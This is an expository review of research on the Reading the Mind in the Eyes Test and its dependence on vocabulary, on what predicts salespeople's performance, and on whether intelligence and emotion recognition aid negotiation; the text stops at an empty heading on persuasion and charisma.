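Item 24 shows a man's eyes with the words "pensive", "irritated", "excited" and "hostile". The correct answer is "pensive". Suppose two people both see that the man has something slightly worrying on his mind, but only one knows the word "pensive" and answers correctly. The other chooses "irritated", the closest word they know, and loses a point despite reading the face just as well. They would have answered correctly if the word had been "thoughtful".

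A good vocabulary can also help someone who can't read the face. Item 26 offers the choices "alarmed", "shy", "hostile" and "anxious". A person who knows that "alarmed" and "anxious" mean nearly the same thing might reason that neither can be the single correct answer. That leaves "shy" and the correct answer, "hostile".

The glossary should prevent the first problem, but people hardly use it. In the 2001 study, nobody checked more than two words. In *The Effect of the Glossary on the Reliability and Performance* (Toloza-Muñoz, González-Mendoza and colleagues, 2020), 89 students were randomly assigned to use the original glossary, write their own definitions or write definitions of unrelated words. The three groups scored about the same. The students may have already known the words, so the glossary could still help people with smaller vocabularies, if they realise they need it.

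### The evidence from 2001 to 2026

Baron-Cohen and colleagues found a correlation of .09 between the Eyes Test and IQ, and concluded that the test was independent of general intelligence. But they listed IQs for just 29 people, 15 of them autistic. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.29 to .44, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

The same study has better evidence that the test measures something besides intelligence. The autistic adults and the comparison group had similar average IQs (115 and 116), but the autistic adults averaged 21.9 on the Eyes Test and the comparison group 30.9. Groups with the same IQ can still differ in vocabulary, though, and the words in the test make it hard to tell why someone scores badly. According to The Transmitter's *New tests extend prospects for 'reading the mind in the eyes'*, autistic children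 may fail to recognise an emotion or merely fail to name it.

In *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, Peterson and Miller (2012) gave 42 college students a 29-item version of the test with the glossary, along with tests of vocabulary, abstract reasoning and memory for faces. Eyes Test scores correlated at .49 with vocabulary, which explained about 24% of the variance, at .18 with abstract reasoning, and at .01 with face memory.

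The result for face memory is less damaging than it looks, because recognising a face seen earlier is different from reading its expression. Peterson and Miller cite a study in which Eyes Test scores correlated with skill at reading facial emotion but not with face memory. Their own sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the vocabulary correlation is wide, at about .22 to .69, and the difference between .49 and .18 falls just short of statistical significance.

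In 2014, Baker and colleagues combined 77 correlations from 3,583 people and found an average correlation of .24 between the Eyes Test and intelligence. The correlation did not differ between verbal and nonverbal ability, which suggests that the overlap comes from *g* more than from vocabulary. *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test in Autism-Spectrum Disorders* (2018), a meta-analysis of 18 studies, gives more support to a verbal explanation. Scores depended on verbal and overall IQ among people without autism, but seemed to depend less on verbal ability among autistic people.

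Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, found a much stronger relation with vocabulary in two samples of American adults. A single factor fitted the 36 items badly because they had little in common, so the researchers picked out ten that did fit together. In factor models that allowed for measurement error, this short form correlated with vocabulary at .49 among 484 people and .62 among another 210. It correlated at only .34 and .29 with a test of recognising emotions in faces.

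Part of what the items share may be the need to know uncommon words. In the poorly fitting model of the full test, the items with "despondent" and "pensive" as answers had the highest loadings, while those with "flirtatious" and "confident" had loadings close to zero. The answer choices are also rarer in American English than the names of basic emotions. But people were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer when it was a common word (*r* = .10), so the rarity of the answer explains little of why some items are harder than others.

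*Sty in the Mind's Eye* (2021), a meta-analysis by Kittel and colleagues, is the largest summary of how the Eyes Test correlates with other measures. It covers 61 studies and 8,611 people. The test's average reliability was .73. The table gives the average correlations before and after correction for measurement error.

| Measure | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion perception | .33 | .48 |
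| Other theory of mind tests | .29 | .39 |
| Vocabulary | .25 | .32 |
| Cognitive empathy | .14 | .20 |

Eyes Test scores correlate almost as strongly with vocabulary as with other tests of theory of mind. Kittel and colleagues conclude that the test works better as a measure of emotion perception. Even so, vocabulary shares only about 10% of its variance with the Eyes Test after correction, so the test must mostly measure something else. The observed correlation with vocabulary, .25, is nearly the same as Baker's .24 for intelligence in general, so on average knowing more words seems to help no more than being generally intelligent.

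In *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, Hafner, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined students' familiarity with the test's own words instead of their general vocabulary. Among 640 students at three universities, those who were more familiar with the words scored higher. This finding is closer to the problem in item 24, although students who know more of the words may also be more intelligent.

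Hafner and colleagues also asked students how well each word described its photograph. For a quarter of the items, the students rated a wrong answer about as highly as the right one. In one of Olderbak's samples, more people chose a wrong answer to item 17 than the official one, "doubtful". Higgins and colleagues describe a study in China in which over 60% of participants picked the same wrong answer to an item, so the researchers changed the answer key. When two words fit equally well, choosing the official one may depend on fine distinctions in meaning, or on sharing the judgment of the British sample.

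Researchers disagree about how much these problems matter. Higgins and colleagues tested nine samples of 558 to 9,267 people and found no satisfactory factor model for any, which makes it doubtful that the total score measures a single ability. *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2024) replies to two defenders of the test, Murphy and Hall, who think critics focus too much on its internal structure and too little on its relations with other measures. The test's corrected correlation of .48 with emotion perception supports Murphy and Hall, because a test that measured nothing coherent would not correlate that strongly with another measure.

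### Partial correlation

The Eyes Test might correlate with other theory of mind tests just because a good vocabulary helps with all of them. Partial correlation is a way to check this. It estimates how strongly two measures would correlate among people with the same score on a third. Let *a* be the correlation between the Eyes Test and another theory of mind test, *b* the correlation between the Eyes Test and vocabulary, and *c* the correlation between the other theory of mind test and vocabulary. Then

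partial *r* = (*a* − *b* × *c*) / √((1 − *b*²) × (1 − *c*²))

The product *b* × *c* is the correlation we would expect if vocabulary were the only thing the two tests had in common. The bottom of the fraction adjusts for the variance in each test that vocabulary explains.

Kittel's averages supply *a* = .29 and *b* = .25. They don't include *c*, so we will assume a value of .30. The calculation is then

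(.29 − .25 × .30) / √((1 − .0625) × (1 − .09)) = .215 / .924 ≈ .23

The correlation falls from .29 to about .23, and the shared variance falls from about 8% to 5%. If the assumption is roughly right, vocabulary explains some, but not most, of the agreement between theory of mind tests.

This calculation probably removes too little of vocabulary's influence, because vocabulary tests are noisy. We can repeat it with Kittel's corrected correlations of .39 and .32, assuming a corrected value of .40 for *c*. The correlation then falls from .39 to about .30, so allowing for noise does not change the conclusion. Both calculations combine averages from different studies, and neither controls for *g* as a whole.

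The drop was larger in a study of children. Cassels and Birch (2014), in *Comparisons of an Open-Ended vs. Forced-Choice 'Mind Reading' Task*, found that a children's version of the Eyes Test predicted scores on a story-based test of theory of mind at .33. After they controlled for verbal ability, this fell to .14 and was no longer significant. Children's vocabularies are still growing, so they may lose more points to unfamiliar words than adults do.

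### Tests based on stories

The story-based test was Strange Stories, which Francesca Happé designed for autistic people. *What Do You Have in Mind?* describes a story in which a mother brings her daughter's favourite meal and the daughter is unappreciative. The mother says, "That's what I call politeness!" The test-taker decides whether this was true and explains why she said it. Under one scoring system, an explanation gets two points if it fully covers the character's thoughts and feelings, one if it partly covers them, and none if it leaves them out.

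Verbal ability can affect the score at several stages, because people have to follow the story, remember what each character knows and put an explanation into words. Someone who would notice the mother's sarcasm at once in real life might still explain it too vaguely to earn both points. The faux pas test, in which a character says something awkward without realising it, also relies on written or spoken stories. Peterson and Miller point out that one would expect both tests to depend more on verbal ability than a test with photographs does.

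The evidence is mixed on how closely scores on tests of social understanding follow verbal ability. *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum* compared 33 autistic and 33 other children on Strange Stories and on control stories about nature. Verbal mental age, which compares a child's verbal ability with that of typical children of various ages, explained about a third of the variance in scores that other factors left unexplained, equivalent to a correlation of about .58. Some of this may reflect age, since older children know more words and have more experience of people.

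By contrast, *Social Competence in Children with Borderline Intellectual Functioning* found no significant correlation between Strange Stories and verbal IQ in either typically developing children (.20) or children with low IQs (.15). If we replace the assumed .30 in the formula with .15, the partial correlation between the Eyes Test and other theory of mind tests is .26. With .58, it is .18. The partial correlation therefore depends on the assumed value, but it remains positive throughout this range.

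Control stories help to show whether a low score reflects trouble understanding minds or trouble understanding stories. *Training for generalization in Theory of Mind* used stories about physical events that were about as long and complex as the social ones, and let people reread them while answering. In the study of autistic children, the autistic group did worse than the other children on the social stories, even after the researchers controlled for verbal mental age. They also did worse on the nature stories, and the gap was not significantly smaller than on the social stories, so they may have had more trouble with stories of any kind rather than a specifically social deficit.

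Researchers can also subtract each person's score on the control stories from their score on the social ones, but the difference contains the measurement error of both. If the two sets of scores have equal variance, reliabilities of .70 and a correlation of .50, the difference has a reliability of only .40. *Evidence of the role of the cerebellum in cognitive theory of mind* used difference scores for both Strange Stories and the faux pas test, and also controlled statistically for verbal comprehension.

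### Easier words and other kinds of answer

The simplest remedy for the Eyes Test's vocabulary problem is to make definitions easier to find. *The link between basic visual processing and higher-level social cognition* used a version that displays a word's definition when the cursor is over it. This helps people who realize they don't know a word, but not those who wrongly think they do.

Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues (2024), in *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)*, filmed actors expressing particular mental states and used answer options at or below an American fifth-grade reading level, such as "confused" instead of "baffled". Because they had told the actors what to express, the right answer no longer depended entirely on a vote. Scores on the new test were slightly less related to vocabulary than scores on the original. Otherwise the two tests were almost interchangeable,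 since half of one correlated with half of the other nearly as well as the two halves of each test correlated with each other.

This suggests that difficult words were not the main reason people differed on the original test. But Kim and colleagues chose items partly for their agreement with the old test, so the new test would tend to measure whatever the old one did, including vocabulary. Their vocabulary test had only five items and a reliability of .36, so it was poorly suited to detecting an improvement. Some of the new answers, such as "preoccupied", are also not especially easy.

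The test can also let people answer in their own words. *Response format changes the reading the mind in the eyes test performance* describes a version in which three raters checked typed answers against a thesaurus. When the target was "skeptical", they accepted "suspicious" and "leery" but not "confused". People can then score the point without knowing the target word, though they still have to find a word for the expression. They also can't work out the answer by elimination.

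Cassels and Birch's open-ended version for children accepted any answer with the right general tone, so "nervous" would count as correct for "worried". Scores correlated at .29 with self-reported empathy, compared with .09 for the multiple-choice version. Multiple-choice scores rose with age (*r* = .45), as one would expect if growing vocabularies helped, but open-ended scores did not. The open-ended version was also much noisier, which could have hidden a relation with age. The corrected correlations that Cassels and Birch report imply a reliability of about .37, compared with about .66 for multiple choice.

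Open answers may also show how little people can tell from eyes alone. The British Psychological Society reported in 2025 that only about 40% of answers to a free-response version matched even the positive or negative tone of the official answer. People may do well on the usual test partly because the four answer choices hint at what to look for.

Removing words from a test doesn't guarantee a purer measure of social understanding. In Guilford's test, people match facial expressions without naming them, but scores still correlated with verbal ability. People can also match faces by the shape of the mouth or eyebrows without understanding what the faces express.

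### When controlling for vocabulary removes too much

Controlling for vocabulary works best if vocabulary affects only the test score, as it does for the person who sees the man's worry but doesn't know "pensive". It removes too much if words also help people understand one another. Learning the difference between "disappointed" and "resentful" might teach someone to look for it in a colleague. A person who is interested in other people's feelings may also learn more words for them. In both cases, some of what vocabulary and the Eyes Test share is real social knowledge, and controlling for vocabulary removes it.

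Some evidence suggests that language contributes to theory of mind. Olderbak and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which Janet Astington and Jennifer Jenkins followed children over time. Children with better language later did better on theory of mind tests, even after allowing for their earlier scores on such tests, but earlier theory of mind did not predict later language. This fits the evidence from deaf children, though better language may also have helped children understand the test questions.

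Controlling for vocabulary also removes some social knowledge from Eyes Test scores, and how much depends on the vocabulary test. Peterson and Miller suggest testing people on the words in the Eyes Test itself. That would be the best way to identify points lost to unfamiliar words, but it would also remove the most knowledge of mental states. Olderbak and colleagues used a test with words such as "handicraft", which removes less of the effect of unfamiliar words and less knowledge of mental states.

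Researchers can report the correlation with and without the control, since the part that reflects social understanding probably lies between the two. For Kittel's averages, the range is only about .23 to .29, so the choice makes little difference. For Cassels and Birch's children, the range is .14 to .33, and whether the two tests are significantly correlated depends on the choice.

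## From 1998: what predicts success in selling

Recognising worry in a photograph or explaining a character's sarcasm shows that someone understands people, but not that they can change anyone's mind. Selling is a more direct test of persuasion, and firms can total each salesperson's sales for the year in units or money. Researchers can then check whether the people who sold the most were also the most intelligent.

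Sales totals are an imperfect measure of persuasion. A mediocre salesperson with a rich territory and a popular product may outsell a brilliant one without them. Someone who makes twice as many calls will probably sell more without being more persuasive. Totals also don't distinguish generic from targeted persuasion, since a standard pitch that works on most customers can bring in as much money as pitches tailored to each one.

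### Supervisors' ratings and counted sales

Many studies of salespeople measure performance by a supervisor's rating instead of objective sales (sales counted in units or money). Vinchur and colleagues (1998), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople*, analyzed the two measures separately. The table gives some of their average correlations.

| Predictor | Supervisors' ratings | Objective sales |
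|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability | .40 | .04 |
| Age | .26 | −.06 |
| Potency | .28 | .26 |
| Achievement | .25 | .41 |

General cognitive ability, also called general mental ability, shared 16% of its variance with supervisors' ratings but only about 0.2% with objective sales. Supervisors tended to rate more intelligent salespeople higher, but those salespeople sold hardly any more than the others.

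Two personality traits predicted objective sales much better. Achievement, the part of conscientiousness that involves striving for success, accounted for about 17% of the variance in sales. Potency, the forceful and energetic part of extraversion, accounted for about 7%. Both traits have more to do with wanting to influence people and working at it than with knowing about people.

Verbal ability has received less attention than general ability. La Grange and Roodt, in *Personality and cognitive ability as predictors of the job performance*, gave a verbal reasoning test to 170 salespeople at a large South African insurance company. Their scores on it did not significantly predict managers' ratings, although some personality scores did. A sample of 170 is usually large enough to detect a correlation of .25, so verbal reasoning probably had little effect on how managers rated them. The study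 did not test whether verbal reasoning affected how much insurance they sold.

### Why the two correlations differ

Supervisors may give salespeople higher ratings just for being clever. An employee who writes clear reports and speaks well in meetings can look like a good salesperson to a manager who rarely sees them with customers. Supervisors also rated older salespeople more highly, although they sold no more than younger ones, which fits this explanation. Ratings may also reflect useful work that sales totals leave out, such as helping colleagues. *Drivers of sales performance* (Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal, 2010) cites a 1999 finding that objective sales explained less than half of the variation in managers' reports of sales performance.

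In other jobs, however, ratings seem to understate the importance of intelligence. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports average correlations of .49 between mental ability and hands-on performance tests and only .27 between mental ability and supervisors' ratings. In one such test, a soldier repairs a broken radio while an observer checks each step. If supervisors everywhere gave clever employees too much credit, mental ability should correlate more strongly with ratings than with test performance. Selling differs from repairing a radio in that it requires another person's agreement. A year's sales also depend on how hard people usually work, while a short test under observation shows the best they can do.

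A second possible explanation is that territory and product affect sales so much that they hide the effect of ability. They surely add noise, but the same noise should have hidden the effects of achievement and potency, and it did not. Noise could make a moderate correlation look small, but it is unlikely to reduce one to .04 while leaving another at .41. However, managers could have given ambitious employees the best territories, which would make achievement look more important than it is.

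Firms that select for intelligence narrow its range among their salespeople, which may also lower its correlation with sales. But this would lower the correlation with ratings too, so it could explain the gap between the two correlations only if the studies of objective sales involved more selective firms.

The small amount of research is a more serious problem. Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal collected 2,105 correlations between sales performance and its possible causes from studies published between 1982 and 2008. Only 12 concerned cognitive ability, and these covered 1,928 people. An average from so few studies can depend heavily on which firms took part. But a 2001 meta-analysis by Farrell and Hakstian gives some support to the near-zero result, since it also found mental ability mostly unrelated to objective sales.

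### Older estimates of the value of intelligence

The correlation of .40 with supervisors' ratings may also be too high. Also in 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a widely cited estimate of .51 for the correlation between general mental ability and performance across all kinds of jobs. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that this estimate relied on too large a correction for restricted range.

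The correction came from studies in which employers tested applicants and measured their performance later. Such studies can need a large correction, because the employer may have rejected most of the low scorers. But in about 80% of studies, researchers tested people who already had the job, and employers had rarely used that test to hire them. The range of their scores was usually much less restricted, yet reviewers applied the same large correction. Sackett and colleagues had earlier reduced the estimate to .31 by leaving out corrections they could not justify.

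*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a still lower corrected correlation of .22, or about 5% shared variance. This second drop may reflect changes in jobs rather than errors in the older data. Sackett and colleagues report one suggestion, that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, so employers judge performance partly by how well people cooperate, which may depend less on intelligence.

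The size of these reductions is disputed. Sackett and colleagues describe a critique by Oh, Le and Roth, who point out that restricted range can matter even in studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the employer hired a small fraction of applicants using something very similar to the test. They think few of the studies meet both conditions.

If Vinchur's .40 were too high by the same proportion as Schmidt and Hunter's .51, the corrected figure would be .40 × .31 / .51, or about .24. The correlation with objective sales would fall from .04 to about .02. The gap between ratings and sales would be narrower, but intelligence would still barely predict how much people sell.

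If intelligence predicts job performance less well than earlier estimates implied, social abilities can also add more to the prediction. Sackett and colleagues put the correlation between ability tests of emotional intelligence and job performance at .22, the same as the new figure for general mental ability. If the two kinds of test correlate at .30 and mental ability correlates with performance at .51, adding the emotional test explains only about 0.5% more of the variance in performance. If mental ability correlates with performance at .22 instead, the emotional test adds about 2.6%. This calculation leaves out personality, which would probably reduce both gains, but it suggests that some of the very low estimates of what emotional intelligence adds, such as Joseph and Newman's 0.2%, may partly reflect inflated figures for mental ability.

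### Mental ability with and without social competence

An average correlation can be near zero because opposite effects in different people cancel out. Verbeke, Belschak and colleagues (2008), in *When Intelligence is (Dys)Functional for Achieving Sales Performance*, proposed that intelligence helps salespeople who are good with customers and harms those who are not. This would be an interaction, where the effect of one quality depends on the level of another.

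Their first study included all 171 salespeople at a Dutch company that sold print advertising. They measured mental ability with a 20-minute test of 40 problems. In each problem, the salespeople saw four similar figures and had to pick the two from another six that belonged with them. They measured social competence with ten self-ratings, such as "I deal effectively with people". The company supplied each person's sales for the previous year, from which the researchers subtracted the person's sales target to allow for differences between regions.

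The second study covered 107 salespeople at 31 Dutch firms in industries such as banking, pharmaceuticals and IT. They sold more complicated products to other businesses, and took a shorter version of the reasoning test online. Some firms would not release their sales records, so managers rated each person from 1 to 7 against the firm's average salesperson, with instructions to base the rating on sales data.

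Neither quality predicted much by itself. Among the advertising salespeople, mental ability correlated with sales at −.16 and social competence at −.01. In the second study, the correlations with managers' ratings were .01 and .11. But the interaction between the two qualities was statistically significant in both studies, explaining 2% of the variance beyond the other predictors in the first and 7% in the second.

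The published coefficients show what the interaction means. If we measure everything in standard deviations from the average, the final model for the advertising company is approximately

predicted sales = −.06 × ability + .01 × competence + .24 × ability × competence

For someone one standard deviation above average in ability and one below in competence, the prediction is −.06 − .01 − .24 = −.31. The table gives the predictions for this and other combinations, with "high" and "low" meaning one standard deviation above and below average.

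| Mental ability | Social competence | Counted sales, first study | Managers' ratings, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +.19 | +.40 |
| High | Low | −.31 | −.42 |
| Low | High | −.17 | −.06 |
| Low | Low | +.29 | +.08 |

Verbeke and colleagues conclude that people high in both ability and competence sold the most, and that people with high ability and low competence sold the least. Both studies support the claim about who sold the least. The claim about who sold the most is less secure, because the coefficients from the advertising company imply that people low in both sold slightly more than people high in both. That difference is well within sampling error, so the study doesn't show which of these two groups sells more.

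Verbeke and colleagues suggest that a clever salesperson with poor social skills explains too much, fails to notice that the customer is lost, and makes the customer too embarrassed to ask questions or describe their needs. Someone less clever may at least not intimidate the customer. This is plausible, but the researchers observed no sales conversations. In the advertising company, clever people who liked to devise their own solutions also sold less, perhaps because the firm's sales scripts worked better. The second study found no such effect.

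The interaction fits the everyday example of someone who is brilliant at analysis but cannot win over a colleague. Social competence and intelligence correlated at only .03 and .04, which suggests that social competence is more than intelligence applied to people. But participants rated their own competence, and self-ratings of emotional skills hardly agree with test results. In the second study, the ratings also correlated at .48 with optimism and .45 with self-esteem, so they may partly reflect confidence. The interaction remained after the researchers controlled for optimism and self-esteem.

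The size of the interaction is uncertain. If there were no real interaction, one at least as strong as the first study's would arise by chance in about 1 in 25 studies. But measurement error makes interactions look weaker, because multiplying two noisy scores gives an even noisier one. With reliabilities of .87 and .76, the product in the first study has a reliability of about .66. The second study makes chance a less likely explanation, but its larger effect relies on managers' ratings. The reasoning test contained no words, so neither study measured verbal intelligence, and the results apply most directly to *g*.

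### Adaptive selling

Adaptive selling is the sales behaviour closest to targeted persuasion. It means changing the sales approach during a conversation, or between customers, in response to what the salesperson notices. For example, a software salesperson might drop a planned demonstration after learning that the customer is mainly worried about retraining staff.

Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal's meta-analysis covered 268 studies and 79,747 salespeople. Adaptive selling correlated with performance at .27, based on 71 correlations, and cognitive aptitude at .23, based on 12. The cognitive aptitude figure combines different measures of performance, including ratings and objective sales, which may explain why it seems to contradict Vinchur's result. Vinchur's correlations of .40 for ratings and .04 for sales average .22, so a mixture of the two could produce much the same number. "Cognitive aptitude"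 also combines general, verbal and quantitative ability.

The paper's summary presents .27 for adaptive selling and .23 for cognitive aptitude as results from a model with several predictors. But these figures are identical to the plain correlations with performance, so they don't seem to account for overlap between the predictors. Adaptive selling and cognitive aptitude correlated at .41 in the same data. Using the formula for partial correlation, we can estimate that adaptive selling would correlate with performance at about .20 among people of equal aptitude, and aptitude at about .14 among people who adapt equally. Each therefore seems to predict some of the variation in performance that the other does not.

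Knowledge of products and customers also correlated with performance (.28). In a regression that includes all three, the standardised coefficient is about .08 for cognitive aptitude, .18 for adaptive selling and .19 for knowledge. Intelligence may therefore help mainly by making it easier to learn the product and notice when to change approach. These coefficients are rough because they depend on a correlation of .41 between aptitude and adaptive selling, which comes from only 301 people. Among the 107 salespeople in the 2008 study, that correlation was −.03.

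A separate meta-analysis of 155 samples found that adaptive selling predicted managers' ratings and objective sales as well as self-rated performance, whereas a focus on customers' needs predicted only self-rated performance. Self-rated performance alone would be weaker evidence, because salespeople often rate their own adaptiveness too, and confident people may give themselves high scores for both adapting and selling.

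Danoch, who heads a company in the interviewing business, makes a stronger claim in a trade article, *Seven Scientific Predictors That Set Million-Dollar Sales Performers Apart*. He writes that a meta-analysis of 139 studies across four decades found adaptive selling to be the strongest predictor of success in selling to businesses. The article doesn't name the meta-analysis, but the description matches Ohiomah, Benyoucef and Andreev (2020), *A multidimensional perspective of business-to-business sales success*, which reviewed 139 studies published from 1980 to 2019.

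In that paper, adaptive selling ranked first in a tally of significant results, not in a comparison of correlations. For each predictor, Ohiomah and colleagues squared the number of significant positive results and divided by the total number of results. This method favours the predictors that researchers have studied most often. Adaptive selling scored 34.2, which corresponds to 37 significant positive results out of 40. The use of technology scored only 20, even though all 20 of its results were significant and positive.

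The order by correlation is different. Customer trust had the highest correlation, at .48. Among the qualities of salespeople themselves, salesmanship (finding customers, presenting a product, answering objections and closing a sale) had the highest, at .44, though Danoch ranks it fifth. That correlation explains little, since people who are good at closing sales will naturally sell more.

How closely adaptive selling was related to success also depended on the job. The relationship was weaker in remote selling than in face-to-face selling, perhaps because salespeople adapt partly by watching the customer. *Reclaiming the contingent nature of the determinants of salesperson performance* (Kerr and Marcos-Cuevas, 2024) examined ten such conditions in 150 more recent studies.

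Mental ability is not among the 31 predictors that Ohiomah and colleagues identified, so even ranking them by correlation could not have shown that adapting to customers matters more than intelligence. They note that few researchers have tested the effect of mental ability on selling to businesses.

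## From 2004: negotiation skill and persuasive ability

Researchers need to know whether persuasive ability exists before they can study what it depends on. A salesperson's good year may owe a lot to that year's customers and products. If there is a stable ability, the same people should succeed across different partners and topics. Verbal intelligence could not explain success that depended only on the situation.

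Most of the evidence comes from negotiation, in which each side tries to get the other to accept terms it would not have offered at first. For decades, most researchers thought that differences between negotiators hardly mattered. *The Smart Negotiator* (Fulmer and Barry, 2004) pointed out that few of them had asked whether intelligence helps, even though it predicts performance in many similar tasks.

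### Whether the same people keep succeeding

Someone who gets a good price in one negotiation may be skilled or may have met an easy opponent. To tell these apart, researchers have each person negotiate with several others, and then divide each result into parts:

result = overall average + negotiator effect + opponent effect + pairing effect

Suppose the average result is 100 points. Ana averages 115 across her opponents, so her negotiator effect is +15. People who face Ben average 90, so his opponent effect is −10. We would expect Ana to get 100 + 15 − 10 = 105 points against Ben. If she gets 112, the extra 7 points come from something about this pairing, or from luck. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues point out in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* that a person's characteristics may suit them to one counterpart and not to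 another. The larger the negotiator effects are compared with everything else, the stronger the case for a stable ability.

In 2008, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and four colleagues used this design with nearly 150 MBA students. Differences between individuals explained 46% of the variance in the points they earned and 19% of the variance in how they felt about the negotiations. The students therefore differed consistently across partners, but they all did the same kind of bargaining exercise, so the study doesn't show whether the same people would succeed on other topics.

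These figures also help explain why earlier researchers found so little. Suppose a negotiator's own skill accounts for 40% of the variance in results, and intelligence correlates at .30 with that skill. In a study where everyone negotiates once, intelligence would correlate with results at only .30 × √.40, or about .19. Averaging each person's results over five opponents would raise the correlation to about .26. Most studies use one negotiation per person, so they are likely to miss correlations this small.

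Consistent success may also come from something other than ability. According to *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, an article from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, the students who did better in the 2008 study included those who cared most about their own results and those who believed that people can learn to negotiate. Gender, ethnic background and physical attractiveness made little difference. A student who wants more points and holds out longer will consistently beat most opponents without understanding any of them. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft found that people also behave much the same way with different partners. That finding fits either explanation, because the consistent behavior could be a skill or a habit such as threatening every opponent.

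### Intelligence, value created and value claimed

A negotiator can do well by making the deal worth more to both sides, which researchers call creating value, or by taking a larger share of it, which they call claiming value. Suppose a job applicant and a recruiter are discussing a contract. An extra week of holiday is worth 1,000 points to the applicant and takes 400 from the recruiter, while an early start is worth 1,000 to the recruiter and takes 400 from the applicant. If they agree to both, each gains 600 points. Many negotiators miss such trades because they assume that whatever one side gains the other must lose. A buyer haggling over the price of a used car has no such trade to make and can only claim value.

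Intelligence seems to help more with creating value than with claiming it. In *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (1998), Barry and Friedman tested graduate management students in two simulations. Cognitive ability made no difference when the students divided a fixed sum, but when they could find trades that benefited both sides, pairs with higher cognitive ability achieved markedly better joint results. In the 2008 study, more intelligent students created more value but claimed slightly less of it, so their own results were not significantly better than other students'.

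The narrow range of ability among business students should weaken both relations, so it doesn't easily explain why only one appeared. A better explanation is that finding trades is a reasoning problem. The negotiator has to compare several issues, work out which matter most to each side, and combine them. Claiming value is closer to persuasion because it means getting someone to accept less than they hoped for.

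*Sense and sensibility* (Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues, 2017) reports a later experiment that paired 130 young adults in Switzerland, mostly students, as recruiters and employees. Each pair had 30 minutes to agree on eight issues, including salary, holiday and moving expenses. They had directly opposed interests on two issues, wanted the same thing on two, and could trade concessions across the other four. The researchers paid participants according to the points they earned. Intelligence, measured by a 20-minute reasoning test with numbers, shapes and words, predicted neither the pair's total points nor either person's share.

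The null result is weak evidence against the earlier results. Each pair negotiated only once, and Schlegel and colleagues estimate that the study was somewhat too small to detect standardised coefficients below .25. They also suggest that the results may differ because Barry and Friedman's task left more room for creative solutions. They reject another possible explanation, that their participants were too similar in intelligence, because scores on the reasoning test varied more than scores on their emotional tests. But the scales of different tests aren't comparable. To rule this explanation out, they would need to show that the participants varied as much in reasoning as the general population does.

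The broadest summary, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein's (2013) meta-analysis *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, is more positive about individual differences. Cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits each predicted some negotiation outcomes, including people's own gains, joint gains and both sides' satisfaction. Effects were stronger in field data than in the laboratory. Sharma and colleagues concluded that researchers had been wrong to think individual differences irrelevant. However, Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, still described the results as relatively weak, and argued that theories of negotiation have to start from the pair of negotiators.

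Personality may matter differently for claiming value than for other kinds of influence. Barry and Friedman found that extraverted and agreeable people did worse when dividing a fixed sum, especially if they had not set high goals. Sociable people may reveal more about what they would accept, and an opponent's opening offer may sway them more. Barry and Friedman also cite conflicting results for Machiavellianism. In a 1985 study, high scorers negotiated better outcomes than low scorers, but a 1983 study found the opposite.

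The design of the exercise can also hide the effect of a trait. Sharma and colleagues found that conscientiousness was the only Big Five trait that predicted no outcome. *From Preparation to Performance* relaxed the tight rules of most laboratory exercises and found that conscientious people spent more time planning and claimed more value. People can prepare for days before a real negotiation, and verbal intelligence might help them prepare. A half-hour exercise with a printed list of points would not show this.

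### Reading the other side

In the Swiss experiment, emotional abilities predicted results better than reasoning did, though they mostly benefited the other person. Participants watched 83 short clips of actors and named the emotion in each. Pairs earned more in total when the recruiter was good at this, but the extra points tended to go to the employee. Recruiters also earned more when the employee scored high on the MSCEIT, the ability test of emotional intelligence. People who recognised emotions well earned no less than others, and their partners tended to find them more cooperative and likeable.

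These findings suggest that understanding people is different from getting one's way with them. A recruiter who notices an employee's disappointment could use it to judge how far to push, or could respond by offering another week of holiday. The details are less certain, because Schlegel and colleagues tested several abilities against several outcomes and many effects appeared in only one role. The benefit to joint gains, for example, depended on the recruiter's ability and was larger in pairs of women. With so many comparisons, some of these patterns could be due to chance.

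Other research suggests that how people use such knowledge depends on what they want. The Program on Negotiation describes an experiment by Gerben van Kleef and Paul van Lange in which selfish negotiators conceded more than cooperative ones when the other side expressed disappointment. The selfish negotiators may have noticed the emotion and given way to avoid losing the deal.

Kong, Bottom and Konczak (2016), in *Negotiators’ emotion perception and value-claiming under different incentives*, varied motivation directly by randomly assigning 60 pairs of students to one of two pay schemes. Students received either a flat $10 or a rate of $6 for every million fictional dollars they secured in a deal over a television cartoon. Those who rated themselves as good at perceiving emotions had a larger advantage in claiming value when their pay depended on it. This fits the idea that people exploit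 what they notice when they have a reason to. But these were self-ratings, so the students with high ratings may have been confident people who pushed harder for money. The Swiss participants also had money at stake, and those who did well on an actual test did not claim more.

Tests of emotion recognition have had some success elsewhere. In a 2007 study that Kong and colleagues describe, sellers who recognised emotions better claimed somewhat more value (a standardised coefficient of .22), although the result just missed statistical significance and buyers showed no clear advantage. Kong and colleagues also cite a study in which salespeople who were better at perceiving emotions sold more cars per month. The number of cars sold is an objective measure, and car salespeople can see their customers' faces. This result is more favourable than the weak relation between general mental ability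 and objective sales, but one study of one trade can't settle the comparison.

### Persuasion and charisma

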